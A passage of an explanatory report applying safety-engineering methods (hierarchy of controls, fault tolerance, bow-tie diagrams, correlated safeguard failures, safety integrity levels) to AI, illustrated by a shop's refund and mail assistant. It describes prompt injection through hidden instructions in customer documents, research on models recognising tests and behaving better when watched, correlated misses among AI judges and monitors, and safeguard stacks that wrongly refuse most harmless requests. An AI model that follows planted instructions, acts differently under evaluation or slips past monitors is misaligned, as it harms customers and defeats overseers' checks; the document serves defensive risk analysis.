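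O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the dangerous text could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long technical paper, where much of the danger may come from the model explaining it to a novice who couldn't follow it alone. Filtering is therefore a poor reason to leave out the output classifier, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences.

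### Elimination may mean not building

NIOSH's example of elimination is to stop using a chemical. The closest equivalent for AI is to stop using the model, or never to train it. Filtering pretraining data looks more like reducing the amount of the chemical, particularly if *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is right that the data is too vast for developers to completely design out knowledge relevant to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

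Ziosi and colleagues say that if a risk remains unacceptable after mitigation, developers should add more mitigations, halt deployment or recall the model. But they discuss this under deployment decisions, separately from their ranking of mitigations, so a developer who works down the ranking starts with data and never reaches the option of not building. The three-step method has a similar gap, since it covers how to design a product but not whether to make one.

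One objection to not building a general-purpose model is that it gives up all the model's benefits to avoid a few of its uses, and that another developer may build one anyway. A developer that decides not to build removes only its own contribution to the risk. That may still be worth doing, but it is a different kind of decision from choosing between a filter and a classifier, and it requires evidence about what competitors would do.

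The decision is easier for the shop. It could handle refunds with an ordinary web form and keep the assistant for product questions. This would be less convenient, but the form could not follow an instruction hidden in a customer's document.

### Is refusal training design or a guard?

Refusal training could count as inherently safe design under ISO/IEC's definition. The definition includes changes to a product's operating characteristics that reduce a risk but don't eliminate it, and refusal training changes how a model operates.

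It makes most sense to classify refusal training as a guard, even though it is inside the model. Safe design ranks first because it removes the hazard, whereas refusal training leaves the capability in place and tries to stop people from reaching it, and people do get past it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also treats training on human preferences as a way to reduce a risk that developers could not remove, with further guardrails behind it. A developer that relies on refusal training and an output classifier therefore has two guards and no design measure.

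Because the model's refusals are classified as guards, they need inspection after any change to the model, just as a machine's guards do after any work on the machine. If the shop fine-tunes a copy of the model on its own refund records, it may unintentionally weaken the refusals, so it should test them again before customers use the new version.

### Are tool permissions elimination or an engineering control?

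Whether restricting a system's permissions counts as elimination or as an engineering control depends on the permission and the hazard. Leaving out a mail tool eliminates the risk of mailing a customer's file to a stranger. A £50 limit on refunds only makes wrong refunds smaller, so it is an engineering control.

NIOSH lists the features of a good engineering control, and the refund limit has most of them. It can be part of the original design, it blocks the payment at the source, and it needs no action from the user. Whether people can tamper with it depends on how the shop sets it up. If any employee can raise the limit from a settings page, someone in a hurry eventually will. The last feature on the list is that the control should not interfere with the work. If a third of legitimate refunds are for more than £50, staff will have to approve many exceptions, and someone will propose a much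 higher limit.

Where the shop puts the rule matters more than its wording. If the shop writes "never refund more than £50" in the assistant's standing instructions but leaves the tool unrestricted, the rule is closer to an administrative control. It works only when the model follows it, and a hidden instruction in a document may cause the model to break it.

Ziosi and colleagues' ranking would put the refund tool's limit third, at the system level, below changes to the data or the model. For preventing bad refunds, the limit should probably rank above both, because it still works when the model is wrong, when an attacker has manipulated the model, and when the developer replaces the model with a new version.

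## Testing and monitoring: finding faults as against preventing or tolerating them

The three-step method has no step for adversarial testing or live monitoring, because neither changes the product, guards it or informs its users. Yet testing and auditing is the largest subcategory in the MIT taxonomy. An older classification from computer engineering includes both testing and monitoring. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sorts the ways of making a system dependable by how they deal with faults.

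### The four means of dependability

A *failure* is a departure from correct service, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist. An *error* is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its model on a record in which an agent paid a refund without checking the order, and the model learns to do the same. This learned behavior is a fault, and it stays *dormant* until someone without an order asks for a refund. Then the assistant marks the claim as valid, which is an error, and if nothing stops the payment, the result is a failure.

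| Means | What it does | Example for the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fault prevention | Keeps faults from arising or getting in | Checking the quality of the fine-tuning data |
| Fault removal | Reduces the number and severity of faults | Adversarial testing, followed by a correction |
| Fault tolerance | Avoids failures although faults are present | A refund tool that looks up the order itself |
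| Fault forecasting | Estimates how many faults there are, how many will appear and what they will probably cause | Estimating wrong refunds per 10,000 claims from a sample |

Avižienis and colleagues group fault prevention and tolerance together because both help a system deliver trustworthy service. They group removal and forecasting as analysis, which gives people grounds for confidence in the system. Removal fits awkwardly there, since it also changes the system. Removal has three steps: verification, diagnosis (finding the fault) and correction. A team that runs tests and files a report has completed only the first. After correction, engineers verify again in case the change caused other problems.

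Some interventions fall under different means, of the four, depending on which system is being considered. Checking fine-tuning data counts as prevention if the system is the model, but as removal if the system is the dataset, because the checker finds and deletes faulty records.

Monitoring is harder to classify because its category depends on what happens after an alert. If an alert automatically restores the previous version, monitoring is part of fault tolerance, which usually consists of detecting an error and recovering from it. If an engineer reads the alert and corrects the system, it is part of fault removal. If the shop only counts alerts to predict next month's losses, it is forecasting.

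### What a failed test changes

Ziosi and colleagues treat risk analysis and risk mitigation as separate stages, and a test belongs to the first. It produces evidence, which changes the risk only when someone acts on it. Say that before launch, testers hide instructions in 500 documents, and in 40 cases the assistant emails a customer's file to a stranger. What matters is which of these happens next:

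- *Repair.* The developer retrains the model to ignore such instructions, and it now fails on 5 of 500 new documents. The risk falls, provided that real attackers write roughly what the testers wrote.
- *Restriction.* The shop limits the mail tool to the address on the order. The model is as easy to fool as before, but a stranger no longer receives the file.
- *Delay.* The shop postpones the launch by a month, and no customer is at risk during that month. If nobody changes anything in the meantime, the original risk simply starts a month later.
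- *No action.* The shop files the report and launches anyway. The risk is what it would have been without the test, or slightly higher if the shop advertises its testing and customers take less care.

Testing can also deter carelessness. A developer who expects testers to try hidden instructions may restrict the mail tool before the test, which lowers the risk. The protection still comes from the restriction, though, and the deterrent effect will probably fade once staff learn that nobody acts on the results.

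Testing also informs the decision to release, but only if some possible result would change that decision. It is therefore sensible to write down, before testing starts, which results would stop the launch. A clean result usually leads to a launch, which exposes customers to a risk they did not face before. Launching may well be right, but it would be strange to count the test that led to it as a reduction in risk.

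*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a related criticism of safety cases for advanced AI, which tend to rely on what developers find (or don't find) in a finished system. It argues that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument for its safety.

### What an alert changes, and how quickly

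People can respond to a monitoring alert in the same four ways, but the harm continues while they choose. Suppose that at 2 a.m. software detects the assistant paying false claims of £49, just under its limit, at one a minute.

| Response | Time from alert to action | Paid out in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Software suspends the refund tool | 1 minute | £49 |
| A person on call suspends it | 30 minutes | £1,470 |
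| A reviewer suspends it in the morning | 7 hours | £20,580 |
| Nobody acts | None | £70,560 a day |

The first three rows are restrictions that differ only in their delay. A repair would usually take longer than any of them, so it makes sense to restrict first. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same order in software maintenance, where engineers often isolate a fault with a patch or workaround before removing it. The shop could also delay new refunds by holding them in a queue until somebody has looked at them.

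An alert can prevent a particular harm only if detection and response are both finished before the harm occurs. There is no time to stop an email once it is sent, but the shop can create some by holding outgoing mail for ten minutes. An answer that helps with a weapon reaches the user within seconds, which leaves almost no time to stop it. A later alert can still lead the developer to close the account, which may prevent the next such answer.

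False alarms lengthen the delay. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations are bad, and the software flags 9 of them along with 2% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then have about 209 flagged conversations to check, of which 9 are bad. At five minutes each, checking them all takes over 17 hours. Making the software more sensitive might catch the tenth bad conversation, but the extra false alarms would slow the response to the other nine.

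### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the testers find nothing at all. If the assistant fails on a share p of its tasks, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

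p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A system that fails at that rate will fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but these tests are not enough to show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests. The Bureau of Indian Standards document therefore suggests, in some cases, calculating the size of the test from a target failure rate and a confidence level.

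The bound also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the graders spot only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, or 0.2% for 3,000 tests. The bound is also weaker when tests resemble each other. A set of 3,000 tests made up of 300 questions in ten wordings each may provide little more evidence than 300 tests, which would put the bound at 1%. The result applies to one version of the system, so strictly speaking the count starts again after every repair.

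### Shifting inputs and hostile ones

The most doubtful assumption is that the tests represent real use. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 test claims included a photograph. If all 30 passed, the upper bound on the failure rate for such claims would still be about 10%. If customers later start attaching photographs to one claim in five, the overall failure rate could reach 2% and still be consistent with the test results.

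Attackers deliberately break the assumption by looking for inputs that make the system fail. Even someone who typed 1,000 random requests into a system with a 0.1% failure rate would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that makes it fail. An attacker can then use that request repeatedly and post it online. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues reported that engineers considered it unfeasible, or not very meaningful, to put a probability on security against intentional attacks. A failure rate measured on ordinary test questions still doesn't provide that probability.

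### Models that recognise tests

Some models can also tell tests from real use. If they behave better in tests, a test that finds no faults partly measures how recognisable it was. Researchers often study this by showing a model transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which is which. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

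*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which the best of nine models scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use across 1,000 transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* itself used 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests, and chose the most effective questions for each of 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. The models respond partly to style, and every model that judged the transcripts found real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

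These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks. They don't show how often it considers the question unprompted, and they assume that it answers honestly. The obvious alternative is to read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test and not mention it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, quote figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude:

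| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentions being tested unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who only read the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often.

This makes low rates elsewhere hard to interpret. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned being tested in under 5% of cases in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates, but says models are probably sometimes aware of a test without revealing it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and found no stated awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Yet for every model, a simple measurement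 of internal activity could separate test prompts from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

That measurement shows that the two kinds of prompt look different inside the network, but not that the model took any particular prompt for a test. To study this more directly, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. In the main set-up, the symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in a safety test called HarmBench and in 14.8% of real conversations. For this model, at least, an exam format was a much clearer sign of a test than a dangerous request. The researchers then tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the network's internal activity before it appeared, and none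 consistently did better than chance.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, and found that the bias fell sharply in almost all the models when each prompt began with a note that it was part of an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, and a 2026 experiment on open models in which similar edits had little or no effect on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link between detecting tests and behaving differently in them, although it examines behaviour in depth for just one model.

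This evidence doesn't justify dismissing every clean test, but it makes the 3/n bound hard to use. Suppose a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Then only 300 of the 3,000 clean tests reflect ordinary use, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. In practice nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises, so nobody can make this correction. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of an advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

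After launch, the shop's real refunds are better evidence than its earlier tests. A random sample of last month's claims represents last month's customers, and because the claims are real, the model can't recognise a test and behave differently. But every failure in the sample has already cost someone money, which is a good reason to start with a few hundred customers.

### What is a fault in a trained model?

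Removing a fault requires knowing what counts as one. Avižienis and colleagues say that a system fails when it departs from its specification, or when the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. The programmers of a refund program can check its specification to see what it should do when a customer has lost the receipt, but a trained model has no such document. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, the choice of training data and the formula that scores the model's errors during training take the place of a specification.

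The shop can partly fill this gap, because it has refund rules and can judge a payment against them. "Serious help towards a weapon" is much harder to specify. Two experts may disagree about whether an answer gives such help, with no written rule to settle it. Avižienis and colleagues accept that people can dispute whether something is a failure, and that they sometimes recognise one only by its consequences.

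People who agree on what the failure was may still disagree about which fault caused it. When the assistant emails a file to a stranger because of a hidden instruction, the instruction is an external, malicious fault. The model's tendency to obey text in documents is a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets an external one cause harm. The shop's decision to give the assistant an unrestricted mail tool is arguably a third fault. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so all three can count.

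The most practical choice is a cause that one can change and whose absence would have prevented the failure. For the shop, that is the mail tool. The developer should still work on the vulnerability, since other customers have mail tools too. One risk is that each party will name the fault that the other has to fix.

### Does retraining remove a fault or hide it?

In ordinary software, diagnosis ends when a developer finds the faulty line of code. A developer can retrain a model without diagnosing the fault, by collecting the prompts that failed, adding examples of the right behaviour and training until those prompts pass. This may remove the fault, or it may only stop the original wording from triggering it, while another wording still does.

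Running the same tests again cannot show whether retraining removed the fault or only hid it, because the developer has just trained the model on those tests. The Bureau of Indian Standards recommends keeping test data independent of training data, if necessary by having separate teams or organisations do the testing. New prompts from people who never saw the old ones are more informative, as is a little fine-tuning on unrelated material, of the kind that can undo unlearning. If the old behaviour returns, the retraining only hid the fault, while its absence strengthens the case for removal but does not prove it.

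Retraining can also disrupt behavior that was already correct. In conventional software, engineers usually design safety measures so that they don't interfere with each other, and can test each one separately. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that in a trained model, data added to address one risk also affects the measures against others. Examples that teach the assistant to reject false refund claims might make it reject genuine warranty claims. Regression validation after a repair therefore has to include every test the model had already passed.

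Training on failed tests may also teach a model what tests look like. Heidari and colleagues studied the Olmo models, whose developer publishes versions from several stages of training. The models' internal representations of test prompts and real ones already differed after pretraining, and fine-tuning made the difference clearer. Li and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Neither result shows that training on failed tests was the cause, but both are reasons to keep some tests, and their general style, out of the training data.

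Corrections outside the model are easier to check. If the refund tool looks up the order before it pays, an engineer can read that rule and test it on every kind of order the shop has. The fault may remain in the model, so this is fault tolerance rather than fault removal.

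## Barriers before and after the harmful event

Safety engineers often sort interventions by whether they act before or after a particular harmful event, and they usually draw the result as a bow-tie diagram. For example, the refund tool stops a bad payment by looking up the order before it pays. If an alert leads someone to suspend the tool after the first bad payment, that stops only later ones.

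### Drawing a bow-tie

The diagram has one event in the middle, like the knot of a bow tie, with causes fanning out to the left and consequences to the right. An engineer draws it in five steps:

1. Name the hazard that people are trying to control.
2. Choose the *central event*, usually the moment when they lose control of the hazard.
3. On the left, list the causes that could lead to the event.
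4. On the right, assume that the event has happened and list its possible consequences.
5. Put the barriers on the lines. A *preventive barrier* lies between a cause and the event, and a *mitigating barrier* lies between the event and a consequence.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes the bow-tie as two older diagrams joined together. The left half is a fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The right half is an event tree, which works forwards from the event and branches according to whether each safeguard succeeds.

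For the shop's assistant, the hazard is the reach of its mail and refund tools. Let the central event be that the assistant carries out an action it has no authority for. A small bow-tie might then contain these paths:

| Side | Cause or consequence | Barrier on that path |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A document contains a hidden instruction to mail a file to a stranger | The mail tool sends only to the address on the order |
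| Left | The model has learned to pay without checking the order | The refund tool looks up the order itself |
| Left | A customer talks the assistant into a £900 refund | The refund tool rejects sums above £50 |
| Right | The assistant repeats the bad payment all night | Software suspends the refund tool after an unusual run of payments |
| Right | A stranger opens the customer's file | The assistant sends files as links, which staff can cancel |
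| Right | The stranger uses the file for fraud | The shop warns the customer and locks the account |

The table has six barriers, but each path has only one. The £50 limit, for example, would not block a hidden instruction to send mail. Drawing the paths separately shows this more clearly than listing the six barriers. The diagram assumes that accidents follow paths from cause to harm, an assumption questioned in a later section.

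Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, asked 35 developers of AI agents at IBM to each draw a bow-tie diagram for a risk that their team had tried to reduce. The controls they described included human oversight, access control and limits on what the agent could do. Many of these worked by reducing the autonomy that made the agent useful. The developers lacked reliable ways to assess whether their controls worked, so a barrier on such a diagram may not be effective in practice. Eight developers worried about agents breaking the rules they had been given, usually in a prompt, and one complained that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints".

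### The same filter can be on either side

Whether a barrier is preventive depends on what it is supposed to prevent. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives a bow-tie for help with biological weapons. The preventive barriers are training-data filtering and red teaming (adversarial testing) before release. The reactive (or mitigating) barriers are output censorship and know-your-customer policies, which require developers to check who their customers are.

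The stated event is an AI providing information on how to create dangerous bioweapons. If "providing" means that the user receives the information, an output filter must act before the event and should be classed as preventive. Customer identity checks should be too, since they can keep a dangerous customer from asking. Placing both measures after the event makes sense if the event is that the model *can* produce the information, but Gipiškis and colleagues call that capability the hazard.

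Choosing a later point on the path as the harmful event changes the barriers' labels one at a time. The last column adds a barrier outside the developer's control: companies that make DNA to order can refuse a suspicious request.

| Central event | Filtering training data | Identity checks | Output filter | Screening DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can give the help | Preventive | Mitigating | Mitigating | Mitigating |
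| The model writes the answer | Preventive | Preventive | Mitigating | Mitigating |
| A user receives the answer | Preventive | Preventive | Preventive | Mitigating |
| Someone obtains the pathogen | Preventive | Preventive | Preventive | Preventive |

The barriers are the same in every row. A company that reports three preventive barriers may therefore have the same protection as one that reports one preventive barrier and two mitigating ones. To compare them, a regulator would first have to choose a single event for both. "A user receives the answer" is probably the best choice for a developer, because after that point the developer no longer controls the information and other people are responsible for most of the remaining barriers.

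Touzet and colleagues use a different event, in which people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. They put red teaming, limits on computing power and interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) on the left. The right side has internationally coordinated shutdown, incident response and human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person supervises or approves what the agent does.

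The last of these is surprising, because if people have already lost effective control, a person who approves the agent's actions has presumably lost it too. The placement could still work if the loss is partial, for instance if the agent ignores its instructions but cannot make a payment without a person's signature. For the shop, an employee who approves each refund before the tool pays it would clearly be a preventive barrier.

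Both published examples also treat red teaming as a barrier, but a more careful diagram would instead show the repair or restriction that followed the test.

### Layers, holes and the rule of independence

Engineers usually build in several barriers, so that the system stays safe when some of them fail. This is called *defence in depth*. A nuclear plant, for example, has reliable equipment for normal operation, surveillance to catch faults, and emergency plans in case these are not enough.

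The psychologist James Reason illustrated defence in depth with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer of protection, and its holes are the conditions in which that layer fails. An accident normally gets through only when the holes in all the slices line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth when describing their approach to safety.

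A second safeguard adds less protection when it tends to fail in the same situations as the first. In the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis to decide which safeguards to count. A safeguard counts only if it can stop the event by itself, doesn't depend on whatever caused the event, and still works when the other layers have failed. Suppose a tank has an overflow alarm and an automatic shut-off valve that both read the same level sensor. A stuck sensor disables both, so the engineers count them as one layer.

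This rule is harsh on many AI safeguards. Suppose a hidden instruction has taken control of the shop's assistant and wants a customer's file. Four safeguards stand in the way:

- A standing instruction tells the assistant never to mail files to strangers. It doesn't count, because the model that should follow it is the one that has gone wrong.
- The assistant reviews its own action before sending. This doesn't count either, for the same reason.
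- A member of staff approves the email after reading the assistant's summary of it. This looks like a separate layer, but the assistant writes the summary. It counts only if the member of staff sees the real email and its attachment.
- The mail tool sends only to the address on the order. This counts, provided that the assistant cannot edit the order.

Gipiškis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to backup systems, which they say should not rely on the factors that made the original system fail. If an AI system operates an aircraft's landing gear, the backup should be mechanical or hydraulic, because a second AI system might have the same fault.

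### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose three barriers each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same case with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's misses come from one cause that defeats all three at once. The shared cause accounts for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all cases. Each barrier also misses another 9% for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide with a probability of 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is

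0.01 + 0.0007 = 0.0107

or about 1 in 93. Nine tenths of the misses are still independent, but the system lets through almost eleven times as many dangerous cases.

Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the *beta factor*. With n barriers that each miss a share p of cases, the approximate rate at which all of them miss is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Adding barriers shrinks only the second term:

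| Barriers, each missing 10% | All misses independent | A tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

With a shared cause, adding barriers cannot bring the overall failure rate below 1 in 100. A fourth barrier barely helps, whereas halving the shared fraction of failures to a twentieth would lower the failure rate of three barriers from 1 in 93 to 1 in 171. Someone with money for one more improvement should therefore look for the shared cause before adding another barrier.

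Shared causes can also prevent a system from meeting a common kind of safety goal. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Even a system with three barriers does not meet this goal if one failure can disable all three.

Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If they were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 1 time in 10. The question is where AI safety techniques fall between these figures.

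### Shared failure modes in alignment training

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend with seven conditions that might cause those techniques to fail. For example, a model might pretend during training to share its developers' aims, or judging an answer might be no easier than producing it.

Three of the techniques are fairly easy to add to current training methods. They train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI system's ratings, or on a weaker system's supervision. In Dung and Mai's analysis, five of the seven conditions could make all three fail, so using all three may not give much more protection than using one.

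Other combinations look better, such as *debate* with *representation engineering*. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and in representation engineering, developers adjust the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Only one of the seven conditions threatens both techniques, namely that the model carries its training over to new situations in a dangerous way. That condition threatens six of the seven techniques, so combining them may do little about it. Dung and Mai also warn that nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice.

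This theoretical, self-described exploratory analysis identifies conditions in which two techniques could both fail, but not how often they would. Some entries in its summary table are also doubtful. For example, the table lists no special weakness to deception or to collusion between systems for a technique in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, but according to the text, that technique may be prone to both.

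### Measurements from 2026

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards on AI agents fail together. The test used written examples of actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a database, and 560 of them were actions that a safeguard should block. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were chat models that read the action and decide whether to allow it.

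| Safeguards | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges from one company | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Three judges from one company | 0.2% | 4.6% (26 of 560) |

The two judges in the second row each missed 59 actions, 29 of them in common, so assuming that only a tenth of misses are shared would be far too optimistic for these judges. The third judge caught three more actions. The rules and a single judge together let through far fewer actions than the three judges did.

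Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang converts each result into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek together gave the protection of about 1.3 independent layers, in the same range as two judges from one company. The rules and a judge together gave the protection of about 1.9 to 2.1 layers.

The study also shows why a safeguard's own score can mislead a buyer. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

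These results probably overstate how well the rules work. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections of examples and patched them after failures on another. On the third, which covered cloud systems that the rules were not written for, they missed 53% of the dangerous actions. On a collection from another research team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The tests also did not include attacks adapted to the safeguards. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges in the main data but states that independence was not established.

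The miss rate also depends on what counts as a catch. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. Under the process-industry rule, sending a case for review counts as a barrier only if a reviewer responds in time.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around two older open models, using attacks that adapted to each safeguard. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No two safeguards had failures correlated clearly above that level. This suggests that much of the overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered regardless of the safeguard, though it doesn't show that the safeguards were independent.

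### Where shared failures come from

Several causes could make the shop's barriers fail together:

- *The same base model.* If the assistant and the filter that checks it are versions of one model, a disguised request that fools the first may fool the second. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that products built on a few large models may all fail in the same way.
- *The same training data.* Two companies can train separate models on much the same web text, with the same gaps.
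- *The same operator.* One employee with the right password may be able to raise the refund limit, turn off the alerts and cancel the reviews.
- *The same input.* A filter and a reviewer who both see a shortened version of a document will both miss an instruction in the part that was cut.
- *The same blind spot.* Some cases are hard for every safeguard, even if its makers have nothing in common.

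A buyer may not know which model is running. In Yang's study, an earlier version than the one requested answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to one judge. In 36 of those batches, only a field in the log showed the substitution. A buyer who pays for two different models as a precaution should check that both are running.

Blind spots are the hardest of these causes to remove. Suppose 90% of dangerous cases are easy, and each of three barriers misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each barrier misses 55% of those. Every barrier then misses 10% overall, as before. Suppose also that nothing connects the barriers, so that their misses are independent within each group. All three miss the same case with a probability of

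0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ = 0.0168

or about 1 in 60. That is worse than the example with a shared cause, although these barriers share no component, supplier or operator. An attacker can make it worse still by sending only hard cases, of which all three barriers miss about 1 in 6.

Yang cites work by Eckhardt and Lee showing that separately written conventional programs can fail on the same inputs just because some inputs are harder than others. For the AI judges, Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap in failures, depending on the method, so it is unclear how much a developer could gain by removing shared components.

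### Why dependent layers can still help

A correlated barrier is usually better than no barrier. For two barriers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same cases, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact rate at which both miss:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two barriers' misses. If each barrier misses 10% and ρ is 0.4, the combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%. This is much worse than the 1% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates, but the second barrier still prevents more than half of the harm that the first would have let through. Adding a second judge also roughly halved the misses in Yang's data.

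Adding a less accurate safeguard can reduce risk more than adding a more accurate one if its failures are independent of the existing safeguard's. Suppose the shop already has a judge that misses 10% of cases and can add one more safeguard. If it adds a second judge that also misses 10%, and the two judges' misses have a correlation of 0.4, both will miss 4.6% of cases. If it instead adds a cruder rule that misses 30% but fails independently, both safeguards will miss only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Dung and Mai apply similar reasoning to research funding, suggesting that a less reliable technique may deserve priority if it fails in different conditions from the existing ones.

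Each extra layer can also block something harmless. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their full set of safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, although measurements of the separate safeguards had predicted 60%. The combined safeguards also let through more attacks than predicted in every comparison precise enough to tell. The shop should therefore test its barriers together, with both harmful and ordinary requests, before deciding whether to add another.

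The analysis should also check whether barriers on opposite sides of the bow-tie depend on the same part. For example, if staff learn about bad emails only from the filter that failed to stop this one, they won't know to cancel the link to the customer's file, even though the two barriers seem independent and sit on opposite sides of the diagram. A daily check of sent mail against the addresses on orders would give staff another way to find out, though possibly after the stranger has opened the file.

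## Functional safety: grading the AI's role and the reliability demanded

A bow-tie diagram shows where each barrier sits but not how reliable it must be. Engineers set reliability targets in functional safety, the discipline that IEC 61508 covers. This is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. It includes a valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler rises, but not a thick wall around the boiler, because the wall doesn't respond to anything.

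### Random and systematic failures

Engineers use the hazard analysis to specify what a safety function must do. They use the risk assessment to specify its *safety integrity*, which is how likely it is to work when needed. In an example from IEC's (2022) overview of its own standard, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The valve has to reduce the risk by a factor of 150, so it may fail on no more than 1 in 150 *demands* (occasions when it is needed).

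A valve can fail in two ways. A *random hardware failure* happens because a part has degraded. A *systematic failure* has a definite cause in the design, the software or the way people use and maintain the equipment. For example, if an engineer specified the wrong opening pressure, an identical replacement valve will also open at the wrong pressure.

In the 1970s designers concentrated on random failures, but complex systems required more attention to systematic ones. IEC cites a study by the UK's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The main cause was the specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation in 6%. In about two thirds of the incidents, the fault was therefore present before anyone used the system.

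A trained model's mistakes are mostly systematic in this sense. If a refund classifier accepts a forged receipt today, it will probably accept the same receipt tomorrow, and running a second copy on another server will not change that.

### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For functions that face no more than one demand a year, the bands are:

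| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

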